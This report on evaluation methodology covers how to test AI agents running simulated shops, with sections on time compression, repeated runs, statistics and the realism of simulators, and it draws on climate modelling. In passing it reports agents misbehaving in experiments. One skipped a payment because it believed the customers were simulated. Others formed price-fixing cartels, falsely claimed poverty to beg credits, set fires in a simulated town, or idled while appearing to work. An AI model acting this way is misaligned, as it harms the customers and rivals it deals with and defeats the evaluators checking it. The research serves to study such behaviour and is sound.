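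The company runs at the same pace in the 50-day and 500-day versions, so comparing them doesn't show whether a faster clock distorts results. The shorter version also changes the agent's task, since an agent with 50 days left has less reason to invest than one with 500. To learn how the first 50 days of a long project would go, an evaluator should tell the agent it has 500 days and stop the run after 50.

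### How agents keep track of time

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains that a standard language model observes tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, but does not directly perceive how long they take. An agent learns the time from clocks, dates and other clues in its text, so a simulated date can stand in for a real one. This makes time easier to compress, but the agent's behaviour may then depend on which clues the simulator supplies.

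In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how well agents manage real time. They gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. Claude Fable 5.1 typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9, GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.8 and GPT-6 Astra by 1.2. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long, while Astra worked 12.1 times as long. But Astra didn't always spend the time working. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed and could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then deliberately slept.

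Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents after a run how long it had taken. When they removed the time clues from the record, the typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable 5.1. These experiments cover minutes to days, so they don't show how well an agent would keep to a schedule over months.

Agents also misjudge how much time passes between messages. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which they had to decide whether to use a tool again. The models often ignored the time that had passed and relied on old information or checked again too soon. A shop agent with this weakness might treat a price quoted in March as valid in June. A simulator that delivers a message every few hours would give it fewer chances to make this mistake than a real shop with long quiet periods.

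An agent's performance can also depend on whether a deadline is set in turns or in real time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents reached a deal in nearly every negotiation when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was real time, their results often improved substantially if they could see how much time was left. If a simulation's clock moves only when the agent acts, a deadline works more like a turn limit, so the test may overstate how well the agent would meet deadlines in a real shop.

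To avoid this, evaluators should give the simulated agent exactly the clocks and timestamps that the real one will have, and all of them must match the simulated date. Jung and colleagues intercept programs' requests for the computer's time and return the simulated time instead. Without this step, an agent's scheduled jobs could run on the wrong simulated day, and an agent that checked the computer's clock could discover that only six hours had passed during a simulated year.

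### Behaviour near the end of a run

Unlike a real business, a simulation usually has an end date, and the agent often knows when it is. In Vending-Bench 2, only the final bank balance counts, so the agent has a reason to stop buying stock in the last weeks and no financial reason to keep a customer who would return after the simulation ends.

Agents in the software company simulation planned for the end of the run. On day 469 of its best run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a cash forecast in which weekly operations spending fell from $35,000 in week 68 to $14,000 in week 71. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, yet finished second among the models because it had kept its cash. That is a good result if the company closes on day 500, but an owner who wanted to keep it running would have had to rebuild the customer base.

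An agent's behaviour can also change late in a run because the agent believes it is in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that stops paying refunds in December might therefore be preparing for the end of the year, or it might have concluded that no real person would lose money.

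An evaluator can separate these explanations by telling half of the agents that the shop closes on day 365 and the other half that it will continue for a second year. If only the agents that expect the shop to close stop paying refunds, the end date is probably the cause. If both groups stop, the evaluator has to look for another reason. To support a claim about a continuing business, the evaluator should use the runs in which agents expect a second year, stop them at day 365, and count the remaining stock and regular customers as well as the cash.

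## Repeating the run to see how much outcomes vary

Even a realistically paced simulation shows only one of the years a shop could have had. If the evaluator runs the same agent again, a different supplier may close, the agent may word an email differently, and the year may end in bankruptcy instead of profit. Evaluators therefore need a set of runs, which climate scientists call an ensemble. What they can learn from the differences depends on what they changed between runs.

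### Three kinds of ensemble

Climate scientists can start one model from slightly different states, change uncertain numbers inside it, or compare models that different teams have built.

| What differs | Climate example | Agent example | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The weather on the first day | The agent's random choice of words, or the day a supplier closes | Chance, or internal variability |
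| Settings | How fast cloud droplets turn into rain | The prompt, the size of the memory, or customers' sensitivity to price | Dependence on choices that could reasonably have been different |
| Model | Models from different research centres | Simulators from different teams | Disagreement about how to represent the world |

Varying the starting state can't replace varying the model's settings. A hundred runs of one climate model from different starting states give a precise average, but that average may be wrong if the model represents clouds incorrectly. Modellers can test for this by varying the cloud settings within the range that measurements allow. *Extreme metrics from large ensembles*, a study of how many runs scientists need to estimate extreme weather, suggests that designers of ensembles (sets of runs) consider varying such settings as well as starting states.

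### Forty runs of one climate model

The presentation *Uncertainty in Climate Change Projections over North America* describes 40 runs of an American climate model from 2000 to 2060. All the runs had the same greenhouse gases and began with the same ocean, land and sea ice. Only the starting state of the atmosphere differed, which the modellers took from different days in December 1999 and January 2000. That difference was enough to make Seattle's winter temperature trend vary between runs, even over 55 years.

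Chance affected some quantities much more than others. A single run was enough to detect a rise in average global temperature within about ten years. With only a few runs, a rise in global rainfall was not detectable until the mid-2020s. With five runs, the forcing's effect on air pressure outside the tropics was undetectable throughout the simulation.

The 40 runs also help explain why different climate models disagree. In a comparison of 21 other models with one run each, the projected trends for 2005 to 2060 varied widely, and internal variability probably accounts for at least half of that spread. Similarly, when a leaderboard compares a few runs of each AI model, readers can mistake variation between runs for differences between the models.

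An average of only a few runs can still be far off by chance. Milinski, Maher and Olonscheck (2020) tested this in *How large does a large ensemble need to be?* with 200 runs of a German climate model covering 1850 to 2005. They repeatedly averaged three runs drawn at random, and some of these averages were far from the average of all 200. Reducing the typical error in global temperature to 0.02°C took about 50 runs. Reducing the error in local temperature to 0.1°C took 10 to 30 runs over tropical oceans and more than 50 over most land areas.

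Measuring how much outcomes vary takes more runs than measuring their average. Milinski and colleagues cite research that found it takes at least 30 runs to reliably estimate the variability of El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. With fewer runs, two models can seem to differ in variability when they don't.

The variation matters because the real climate will follow only one path, and a planner in Seattle has to prepare for a range of possible ones. Similarly, a good average doesn't help a shop owner much if their own shop has a bad year.

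However, an ensemble shows how much outcomes vary in the simulation, which may not match how much they vary in the real world. In the American climate model, El Niño returned every two or three years, more regularly than it does in nature. In a simulated shop, the programmer decides how much random noise to add to sales. If they add too little, even a thousand runs will make the business look safer than it is.

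### What counts as a starting state or a setting for an agent

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce two different emails to a supplier, which lead to different replies, and the runs diverge. The simulator adds more randomness when it draws the day's sales or delays a delivery. All of this variation belongs in the same category as the starting state, even when it arises in the tenth month, because it would occur without any deliberate change by the evaluator.

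The order of events should also vary between repeats if the simulator draws it at random. If the same supplier closes on day 90 of every run, the repeats show how the agent's behaviour varies under that one sequence of events. They give little evidence of how the agent would handle a year in which the supplier closes in the first week, before the agent has found another.

Settings are what the evaluator or the owner chooses, such as the harness or the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. When Andon Labs lowered reasoning effort from "Max" to "High" on Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.8's results jumped, while Claude Fable 5's stayed in roughly the same range. An evaluator who tested both models at only one level could badly misjudge the gap between them.

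Some of the prompt's wording can vary between repeat runs. The agent's name in the vending test, Charles Paxton, shouldn't matter, so an evaluator could vary it along with the starting state. The instruction that only the final bank balance counts is a setting, because replacing it would change the agent's job.

To find out whether a setting matters, the evaluator has to repeat the run several times under each version of it. Suppose ten runs with one prompt end with between $2,000 and $9,000, and ten runs with another prompt cover the same range. The difference in wording then probably has little effect, but comparing just one run of each could have shown a gap as large as $7,000.

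### Repeated runs in a replayed world

*ReLiveGym* (October 2026) repeated its runs under several settings. Its eight tasks last between 14 and 61 simulated days and use real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards. In one task, the agent reports the prices of three assets every hour for two weeks. In others, it forecasts political and economic events, picks out Reddit posts that will become popular, or protects a trading account through a broker's website.

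The researchers tested eight models, mostly cheaper ones, with three ways of deciding when to wake. An agent could choose how long to sleep, write a small program that watched for events and woke it, or follow a fixed schedule to which it could add wake times. They ran each combination of model, task and waking method three to six times.

For the five strongest models on each task, the researchers divided the variation in scores among the model, the waking method, the interaction of the two, and repeated runs with the same settings. Repeated runs accounted for the largest share on every task. The choice of model accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the task of recognising when news had settled a question, but only 15 per cent in the brokerage task, where the waking method accounted for 31 per cent.

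Some of the variation between repeats is ordinary noise. Whether an agent sends one particular alert may be luck, and a test with more alerts would average this out. But the researchers treat other differences as behaviour because they persist through a whole run. An agent may keep sleeping too long, forget its instructions or use up its budget early, and a longer list of events would not average out these differences.

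The price-reporting task shows how large these persistent differences can be. When GPT-5.6 luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, chose its own sleep times, it got an average of 68 per cent of the reports right. Each run required about 1,000 reports. If each report had independently had a 68 per cent chance of being right, the standard deviation between runs, a measure of their typical distance from the average, would have been about 1.5 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 43 points. On the fixed schedule, the same model averaged 99.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

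The records of individual runs show what went wrong. One Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, assigned to deliver a daily digest of Reddit posts, worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. In the task of picking popular posts, agents usually kept the sleep interval they had chosen at the start. One run of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-plus woke every 12 hours and scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38.

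A shop owner who deploys one agent gets one such run, so the owner needs to know how likely a bad run is. The owner can also try to reduce that chance. In the popular-posts task, the researchers ran three copies of the agent at once and accepted the recommendations of whichever had done best so far. This roughly halved the variance between runs for agents that set their own sleep times. It cost about 1.6 times as much on average across the waking methods.

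In *ReLiveGym*, the news and prices are the same in every repeat, whatever the agent does. A simulated shop responds to the agent, so outcomes there could vary more between repeats. Most *ReLiveGym* tasks also cover only one stretch of dates, so repeating them gives little evidence of how an agent's results would vary from month to month.

### Five towns with different fates

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports the most dramatic differences. It put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The towns kept New York time, so the simulation took 15 real days and was not fast-forwarded. Agents could trade, pass laws, steal and set fire to buildings, and they died if they ran out of energy. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture of those four models. All five towns began with the same rules, roles and resources.

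| Model in the town | Agents alive after 15 days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals and no violent or property crime |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson, with every agent dead within four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Crimes rose steadily until the end |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few crimes, and no votes before the agents died |
| Mixture | 3 | Crimes rose quickly and then levelled off |

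The Claude town had the most confirmed deception of any town, including 18 cases that typically involved an agent begging for credits by falsely claiming to have none.

Akkil and colleagues ran each kind of town "several times" but don't give the number, and their figures come from one representative run of each. They report that the general outcome was consistent across repeats while the exact numbers varied. This consistency is the main reason to think the models, rather than luck, caused the towns' different outcomes.

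The strength of that reason depends on the missing number of runs. Suppose all the Claude towns survived and all the Grok towns collapsed, in three runs of each. If the model made no difference, a split that clean would still occur by chance 10 per cent of the time. With four runs of each, it would occur about 3 per cent of the time.

The ten agents in a town can't count as ten separate runs, because they talk, vote together and steal from one another. Even agents that share a model can behave very differently. In the mixed town, three agents used Gemini 3 Flash, and two of them committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes while the third committed three. The three had different roles and experiences, so the model alone can't explain the gap.

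Akkil and colleagues also argue that an agent's neighbours affect its behaviour. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of actions in the Grok town but only 0.4 per cent of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed town. This compares one short-lived town with three agents in another. They describe such findings as illustrations, not causal claims, and make no statistical claim about how the models rank. They chose cheaper models over each company's best, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

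The experiment in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* gives little support to the researchers' reported view that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The researchers didn't compare runs of different lengths, and the Grok town collapsed within four days. Repeating the same towns couldn't show whether the agents would behave the same way in the real world, which was the question in Live Science's headline, because every repeat would share the same artificial rules about energy, crime and punishment.

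### Whether two agents really differ

Andon Labs reports that in its internal business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. With so few runs, both the rates and the difference between them are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 43 to 95 per cent for Fable 5 and about 10 to 65 per cent for Opus 4.8.

Fisher's exact test compares the two counts. Of the 24 runs, 13 produced cartels. The test calculates how often chance would split those 13 between the models at least as unevenly as 9 to 4, in either direction, if the model made no difference. The probability is about 10 per cent (*p* ≈ 0.10), which is above the commonly used 5 per cent threshold. The evidence therefore weakly favours the view that Fable 5 forms cartels more often. If the same proportions had held over 24 runs of each model, *p* would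 have been about 0.008.

A small *p*-value wouldn't explain the difference either. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, so it had more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs found that this explained only part of the difference, because the share of emails that proposed or arranged coordination was still more than twice as high for Fable 5.

Fewer runs can be enough when the difference is extreme. In a version of the vending test in which several agents compete, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none of its four. The same statistical test gives a *p* of about 0.005, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the two models played in different games with different rivals, and the rivals may have affected how attractive a cartel was. To separate the effect of the model from that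 of its rivals, an evaluator would have to run both models against the same rivals.

### How much a clean record proves

Serious failures are often too rare to appear in a small ensemble. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If no run fails, the highest plausible failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, known as the 95 per cent upper limit. For more than about 30 runs, this limit is close to 3 divided by *n*.

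| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Cost with GPT-6 Sol at $104 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $520 |
| 12 | 22% | $1,248 |
| 60 | 4.9% | $6,240 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $31,200 |

So an agent with no failures in 60 simulated years could still fail in nearly 5 per cent of years. A company that used it to run 100 shops might see about five failures a year. One failure in the 60 runs would raise the upper limit to about 7.7 per cent.

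These limits apply only to years like the simulated ones. An evaluator can't tighten them by counting each month as a separate run, because an agent that starts a bad habit in March may keep it until December, as the agents that overslept in *ReLiveGym* did.

### Choosing the number of runs

Many tests of year-long behaviour use only a few runs. *MerchantBench*, which simulates an online store for 365 days, tested eight models in two harnesses with 48 runs in total, or three per combination if the researchers divided them evenly. *YC-Bench*, in which an agent runs a startup for a simulated year, used three runs for each of 12 models. The top two, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, averaged $1.27 million and $1.21 million.

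Whether that $60,000 gap means anything depends on how much each model's results vary. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs of the same agent, and each agent is run *n* times, the standard error of the difference between two agents' averages is *s*√(2/*n*). This measures how far chance typically moves the difference. A common rule is to take a difference seriously if it is at least twice its standard error. With three runs each, a $60,000 gap meets this rule only if *s* is below about $37,000, and three runs are too few to estimate *s* well.

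An evaluator can use the same reasoning to plan a test. To have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference *d*, each agent needs roughly

*n* = 16 (*s*/*d*)²

runs. Suppose the shop owner cares about differences of $1,000 and a few trial runs suggest that *s* is $1,500. Each agent then needs about 36 runs, and the whole comparison costs around $7,500 if both agents cost $104 a run. If *s* is only $500, four runs each may do, though with so few the formula is rough and a couple more would be safer.

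Milinski and colleagues offer a more general method for questions that don't fit this formula, such as the median date of a breakdown. The evaluator states the question and the largest acceptable error, then draws smaller groups at random from an existing set of runs to find how large a group must be to keep the error below that limit. If that size is more than half of the existing runs, it is probably too low, because groups that large share many of the same runs and so look misleadingly alike. A set of 20 runs can therefore support a group size of up to about ten.

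The evaluator should choose the number of runs before comparing the results. Someone who keeps adding runs until one agent pulls ahead will eventually find a difference by chance. Giving both agents the same weather, late deliveries and supplier closures in each pair of runs also helps, because much of the luck then affects both agents alike and the evaluator may need fewer runs to see the difference.

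Once chance is no longer the main source of error, the evaluator should spend the remaining money on runs with different settings. An owner who can afford 60 runs might simulate 20 different sequences of events under each of three assumptions about how strongly customers react to prices. Using all 60 on one assumption would give a more precise average, but it wouldn't show whether the agent still makes a profit when customers are more sensitive to price.

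## Comparing several simulators, and what their agreement shows

An evaluator can look for mistakes in a simulator's basic design, which changing its settings can't reveal, by running the same agent in simulators built by different teams. If five simulators all predict that a shop will make a profit, the prediction seems much more trustworthy than if only one did. Climate scientists often reason this way. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) found 118 articles in six leading climate journals that cite agreement between models as a reason for confidence, but thought the field had largely ignored what such agreement means.

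### Why agreement may not be enough

Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, asks whether agreement among models makes a prediction likely to be true, justifies much more confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. For predictions about future climate that scientists have not yet settled, she finds that agreement among current models does none of these, at least through the arguments she examines.

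The argument that agreement makes a result likely to be true assumes that at least one model in the set is probably right. If so, an answer that all the models give is probably right too. This assumption needs support, either from how the modellers chose the set or from its past performance. Climate scientists mostly use whatever models exist, and nobody designed that collection to cover every plausible possibility. They also have no record of successful predictions for the late twenty-first century.

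Evaluators of agents could build up a record of simulators' predictions, but to measure how reliable unanimous predictions are, they would have to count only the cases where the simulators agreed. Suppose five simulators have each predicted profit or loss for 20 real shops, and for 19 of them at least one simulator was right. All five were wrong about the remaining shop, so they must have agreed about it, because there were only two possible answers. If they agreed about only five shops in total, their unanimous predictions were right for four of the five, or 80 per cent, rather than the 95 per cent that 19 out of 20 might suggest.

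Whether agreement among simulators should raise confidence in a prediction depends on how likely they would be to agree if it were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that today's climate models inevitably share some errors, because their builders face the same limits on computing power and scientific understanding. Simulated shops can share omissions too. If none of the five simulators includes customers who learn to talk the agent into discounts, all five may predict a profit whether or not real customers would learn to.

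Evidence is more secure if it would still support its conclusion after one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Suppose five simulators agree on a prediction, and an evaluator then finds that the price elasticities in one of them are badly wrong. The other four still support the prediction if their builders measured elasticities in real shops, but not if all five teams got them from the same language model.

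### Agreement about a cause

Lloyd gives agreement a larger role. Her main example is a set of 14 climate models that simulated the twentieth century 58 times in total. Every model produced warming late in the century. The models differ in many assumptions but share a core account of how greenhouse gases affect the Earth's energy budget. Lloyd builds on the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who argued that if a sufficiently varied set of models shares a causal structure and produces the same result, the same cause is probably at work in the world.

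In her view, this is a case of varied evidence, because each model tests the shared core against a different background and must itself fit observations. She accepts that models may agree because their builders share conventions, which would weaken the argument.

Her reasoning can support some claims about agents. Suppose an agent loses track of orders in three simulators with different customers, suppliers and clocks, always soon after the order details drop out of its working memory. If the simulators also match real shops in other respects, limited memory is a good explanation. The evaluator can test it by enlarging the memory in all three simulators and checking whether the agent keeps track of orders for longer. The agent and its memory software are real in every simulator, so this part of the explanation doesn't depend on a model of them.

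But the three simulators could agree on the cause and still give the wrong date for the first lost order, because the date depends on how many messages a real shop receives. Lloyd's argument is likewise about the cause of warming that scientists have already observed, so it doesn't directly answer Parker, who asks about unsettled predictions of the future.

### Yes-or-no questions and overlapping ranges

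Dethier (2024), in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, accepts much of Parker's conclusion but disputes her explanation. He argues that agreement can be strong evidence when the possible answers exclude one another, even if the models share flaws, but that it is poor evidence when the answers overlap.

One method for yes-or-no questions uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To combine several models, the method multiplies their individual ratios, then adjusts the result for how well each answer, yes or no, explains the agreement between the models.

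Dethier uses an example to show that ten weak and related models can together provide strong evidence for a claim. Each model is only 1.5 times as likely to support the claim if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the ten ratios gives about 58. Dethier then assumes that the claim's falsehood would explain the agreement five times better than its truth would, so he divides by five. The result, about 12, would raise a 50 per cent probability that the claim is true to about 92 per cent.

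However, the result depends heavily on the fivefold reduction. If the ten simulators were exact copies, they would provide no more evidence than one, so the combined ratio would have to fall from 58 to 1.5, a reduction of about 38 times. Allowing for shared errors also leaves less evidence when there are fewer simulators. Five simulators with individual ratios of 1.5 have a combined ratio of 7.6 before the fivefold reduction and about 1.5 after it. Their agreement would raise a 50 per cent probability to only 60 per cent, as a single simulator would.

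Dethier's argument also requires each model to be more likely to support a claim if the claim is true than if it is false. He thinks this is a modest requirement for climate models, because scientists have studied these models so thoroughly that they would probably have noticed one that failed it. Researchers have checked simulated shops much less thoroughly. Suppose agent A is better with patient customers and agent B is better with angry ones. If every simulator contains only patient customers, all of them will rank A first, even for a town where B would earn more.

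A different problem is that simulators can agree on several overlapping ranges at once, and their agreement alone doesn't determine which one the evaluator should report. Suppose five simulators estimate that an agent deceives suppliers in 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 per cent of negotiations. All five estimates fall between 15 and 25 per cent, but they also all fall between 10 and 30 per cent. Dethier makes the same point about equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. If every model gives a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C, every model also gives one between 1 and 5°C.

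Scientists can choose a range if they know roughly how large each method's error is. Dethier's example is the physicist Jean Perrin, who combined several measurements of Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Perrin knew enough about his experiments to estimate their errors, which climate scientists usually can't do for their models. Dethier therefore recommends using the spread of the results as well as their agreement.

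The spread of model results can still be too narrow if the models share errors. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, took the range that contained 90 per cent of model results for global temperature. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it gave the real temperature at least a 66 per cent chance of falling within that range.

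Agreement between simulators is therefore most useful to the shop owner for questions such as whether A earns more than B. To estimate how often A deceives suppliers, the owner needs to know how large the simulators' errors are and how many they share.

### Related climate models

Scientists have made fewer separate attempts to represent the climate than there are climate models. In 2020, 35 groups submitted 89 model versions to the main international comparison, and some of those groups shared assumptions and algorithms. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman showed in 2013 that most models in an earlier comparison closely resembled their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with models from other groups.

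If every simulator counts equally, a group can increase its influence on the average by submitting more versions. Suppose three nearly identical simulators each predict a profit of $10,000 and a fourth, with a different design, predicts $4,000. The ordinary average is $8,500. If the three similar simulators count as one, the average is $7,000. This second average doesn't depend on how many copies a group submits, though it isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

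Equal counting also gives a poor model as much influence as a good one. This became a clear problem when some of the newest climate models projected much more warming than other evidence supported. Climate scientists writing in *Nature* in 2022 called this the "hot model" problem. A simple average of all the models would have overstated future warming, so the IPCC's 2021 assessment combined the models' projections with observed warming and a separate estimate of climate sensitivity.

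Climate scientists can now give a model less weight if it fits observations badly or closely resembles other models. They can also choose a smaller set of less closely related models. But weighting can make a prediction worse if it is based on how well models do at something irrelevant to that prediction.

In a 2019 review of these methods, Abramowitz and colleagues discussed testing the weights by treating one model as the real climate and using the others to predict its future. An evaluator could do the same with simulated shops. The test would be too easy if the set still included a simulator closely related to the one treated as real, and it could not detect an error that all the simulators shared.

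### How many independent simulators a set is worth

A simple formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of additional simulators. Suppose *n* simulators have errors of the same typical size, and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. The variance of their average error, which measures how widely it varies, is then

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

where σ² is the variance of one simulator's error. If the errors were independent, *m* simulators would have an average error with a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of simulators:

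*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five simulators with *r* = 0.6 therefore count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent simulators. If each simulator's profit estimate has a typical error of $2,000, averaging five independent simulators would reduce the error to about $900. With a correlation of 0.6, averaging would reduce it only to about $1,650.

| Average correlation of errors | Effective number with 5 simulators | With 20 simulators | Highest possible |
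|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.6, a thousand simulators would be worth fewer than two independent ones. Three simulators with a correlation of 0.1 would be worth 2.5, so an evaluator gains more from finding different simulators than from adding similar ones. In 2011, Pennell and Reichler used other methods to estimate the effective number of climate models in a set of 24, and also found it to be far below 24.

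To estimate *r*, the evaluator needs cases where the real result is known. They could run every simulator on 30 past months from real shops, subtract the real profit from each prediction, and calculate the correlation between the simulators' errors. Comparing only the predictions would be misleading, because two accurate simulators will also make similar predictions.

A correlation doesn't measure an error that is the same in every case. If all five simulators add an extra $500 to every estimate of monthly profit, this raises their average by $500 but leaves the correlation unchanged. The evaluator should check the average error separately.

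### Checking simulated customers against people

Simulated shops can share errors because the same few language models play many of the roles, and the model under test can even play its own customer. A team that rewrote the code of the original vending test but still used GPT-4o for both the suppliers' emails and the price elasticities would keep many of the old assumptions.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested how much an agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. They used τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service requests, and kept GPT-4o as the agent throughout. Across 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 per cent with GPT-4o, 71.3 per cent with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest gap was between the two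 Claude models, so even models from one developer can give quite different results. They ran each version three times, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had measured each task's difficulty by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with another copy of GPT-4o as the customer, and had chosen three tasks at each success rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50 per cent.

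With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2 per cent, which was close to the simulated figure because large errors at different difficulty levels partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time on the hardest tasks, where the simulated success rate was zero, but only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60 per cent. The average gap across the levels, weighted by the number of human attempts, was 15.1 percentage points.

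Some of these gaps may come from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time will fail all five attempts about a third of the time. Some tasks were probably in the hardest group only because of unlucky runs, and would also have looked easier in a second simulation. Lucky runs would likewise make some tasks in the easiest group look easier than they were.

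The errors were also larger for some groups than for others. The average gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya. A simulator may therefore work fairly well for one shop's customers but badly for another's.

A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that simulators share errors. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the customers simulated by general-purpose models, and its success rate reached 77.8 per cent with the most favourable ones.

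The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by cooperating more and giving more information at the start than people did. GPT-4o used polite language in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15.3 per cent for people. Only 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. Most of the general-purpose models overstated the agent's success, so averaging their results would not have removed the error.

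Four models trained specially to imitate people or play characters had the opposite effect, with agent success rates below the human figure. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' difficulty in following the role-playing instructions. Adding these models to the set might bring the average closer to 63.6 per cent, but only because two unrelated faults offset each other. In another test, instructions meant to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person improved some features of its conversations but made its predictions of the agent's success less accurate.

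Graders can also share errors with simulated customers. GPT-5.1 rated the agent in these conversations as more natural than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. People judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that an automatic check of the final database had failed. Caban warns that several graders can agree perfectly about a conversation with an unrealistic customer, and recommends using graders from different model families.

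These experiments cover single conversations rather than months of business. They show that agreement between simulated customers is weak evidence about real customers, even over a short period. The participants were also following scripts, so customers with their own money at stake might behave differently from them.

### Building a varied set of simulators

Using language models from several developers is a sensible start, but the 31 simulated customers show that it isn't enough. Parts of the set should come from other sources, such as sales records, measured delivery times and people.

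| Part of the simulator | Choice that many simulators could share | Alternatives to include |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | A language model's guesses about demand | Measurements from real shops, with both high and low sensitivity to price |
| Customer messages | One polite language model | Models from several developers, real messages, and people playing customers |
| Suppliers | The same model that plays the customers | Another developer's model, a coded set of bargaining rules, and real wholesalers' past replies |
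| Deliveries and closures | One programmer's assumptions | Delivery records and rules that another team has written |
| Grading | A model related to the agent | Bank and stock records, human raters, and models from several developers |

The agent and its harness should stay the same in every simulator, and the model under test should not play any of the other roles. If the owner is comparing agents built on two different models, neither model should play a customer, supplier or grader.

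The evaluator should also vary the simulator's parts separately. If one simulator has angry customers and dishonest suppliers while another has polite customers and honest suppliers, nobody can tell which difference changed the result. Three kinds of customer and three kinds of supplier make nine combinations. An owner planning 36 runs of each agent could run each combination four times instead of running a single simulator 36 times.

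If agent A earns more in all nine combinations, its lead probably doesn't depend on one team's choice of customers or suppliers. If B wins whenever customers are impatient, the owner should find out how patient the shop's real customers are. Four runs may be too few to show which agent is better in a single combination, but the owner can compare the agents across all 12 runs that each had with one kind of customer.

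Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks of each kind. For a shop, these could include routine orders, angry refund requests and difficult negotiations. The evaluator can then check whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with the simulators.

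## Testing the simulator on a past that is already known

Five simulators can agree and still share an error that only a comparison with real events will reveal. Evaluators can make this comparison without waiting a year for new events. They can choose a past period, have the simulator predict it without using the record of what happened, and score the prediction against that record. Climate scientists call this a hindcast.

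### How a hindcast works

Suppose an agent ran a real shop from March to August, and the owner kept the sales records and the agent's messages. The evaluator first fixes the period and the quantities to predict, such as monthly profit, because choosing them after seeing the results would make it easy to pick the months when the simulator did well.

Next, the evaluator freezes everything that will run: the agent's model version, its harness, the simulator's code and the language models that play customers and suppliers. They withhold the shop's records for those months from the simulator and its builders, but supply the forcing, such as the weather and the number of people who walked past. They then run the simulation several times from the shop's real stock on 1 March and compare the results with the records.

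An average error of $300 in monthly profit means little by itself. Skill compares it with the error of a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (model error / baseline error)

A perfect prediction has a skill of 1, and one that is only as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0. If the baseline prediction for each month is the previous month's profit, and it is wrong by $500 on average, the simulator's skill is 0.4. If the baseline is instead last year's profit for the same month, and its average error is only $250, the skill drops to −0.2 and the owner would do better without the simulator.

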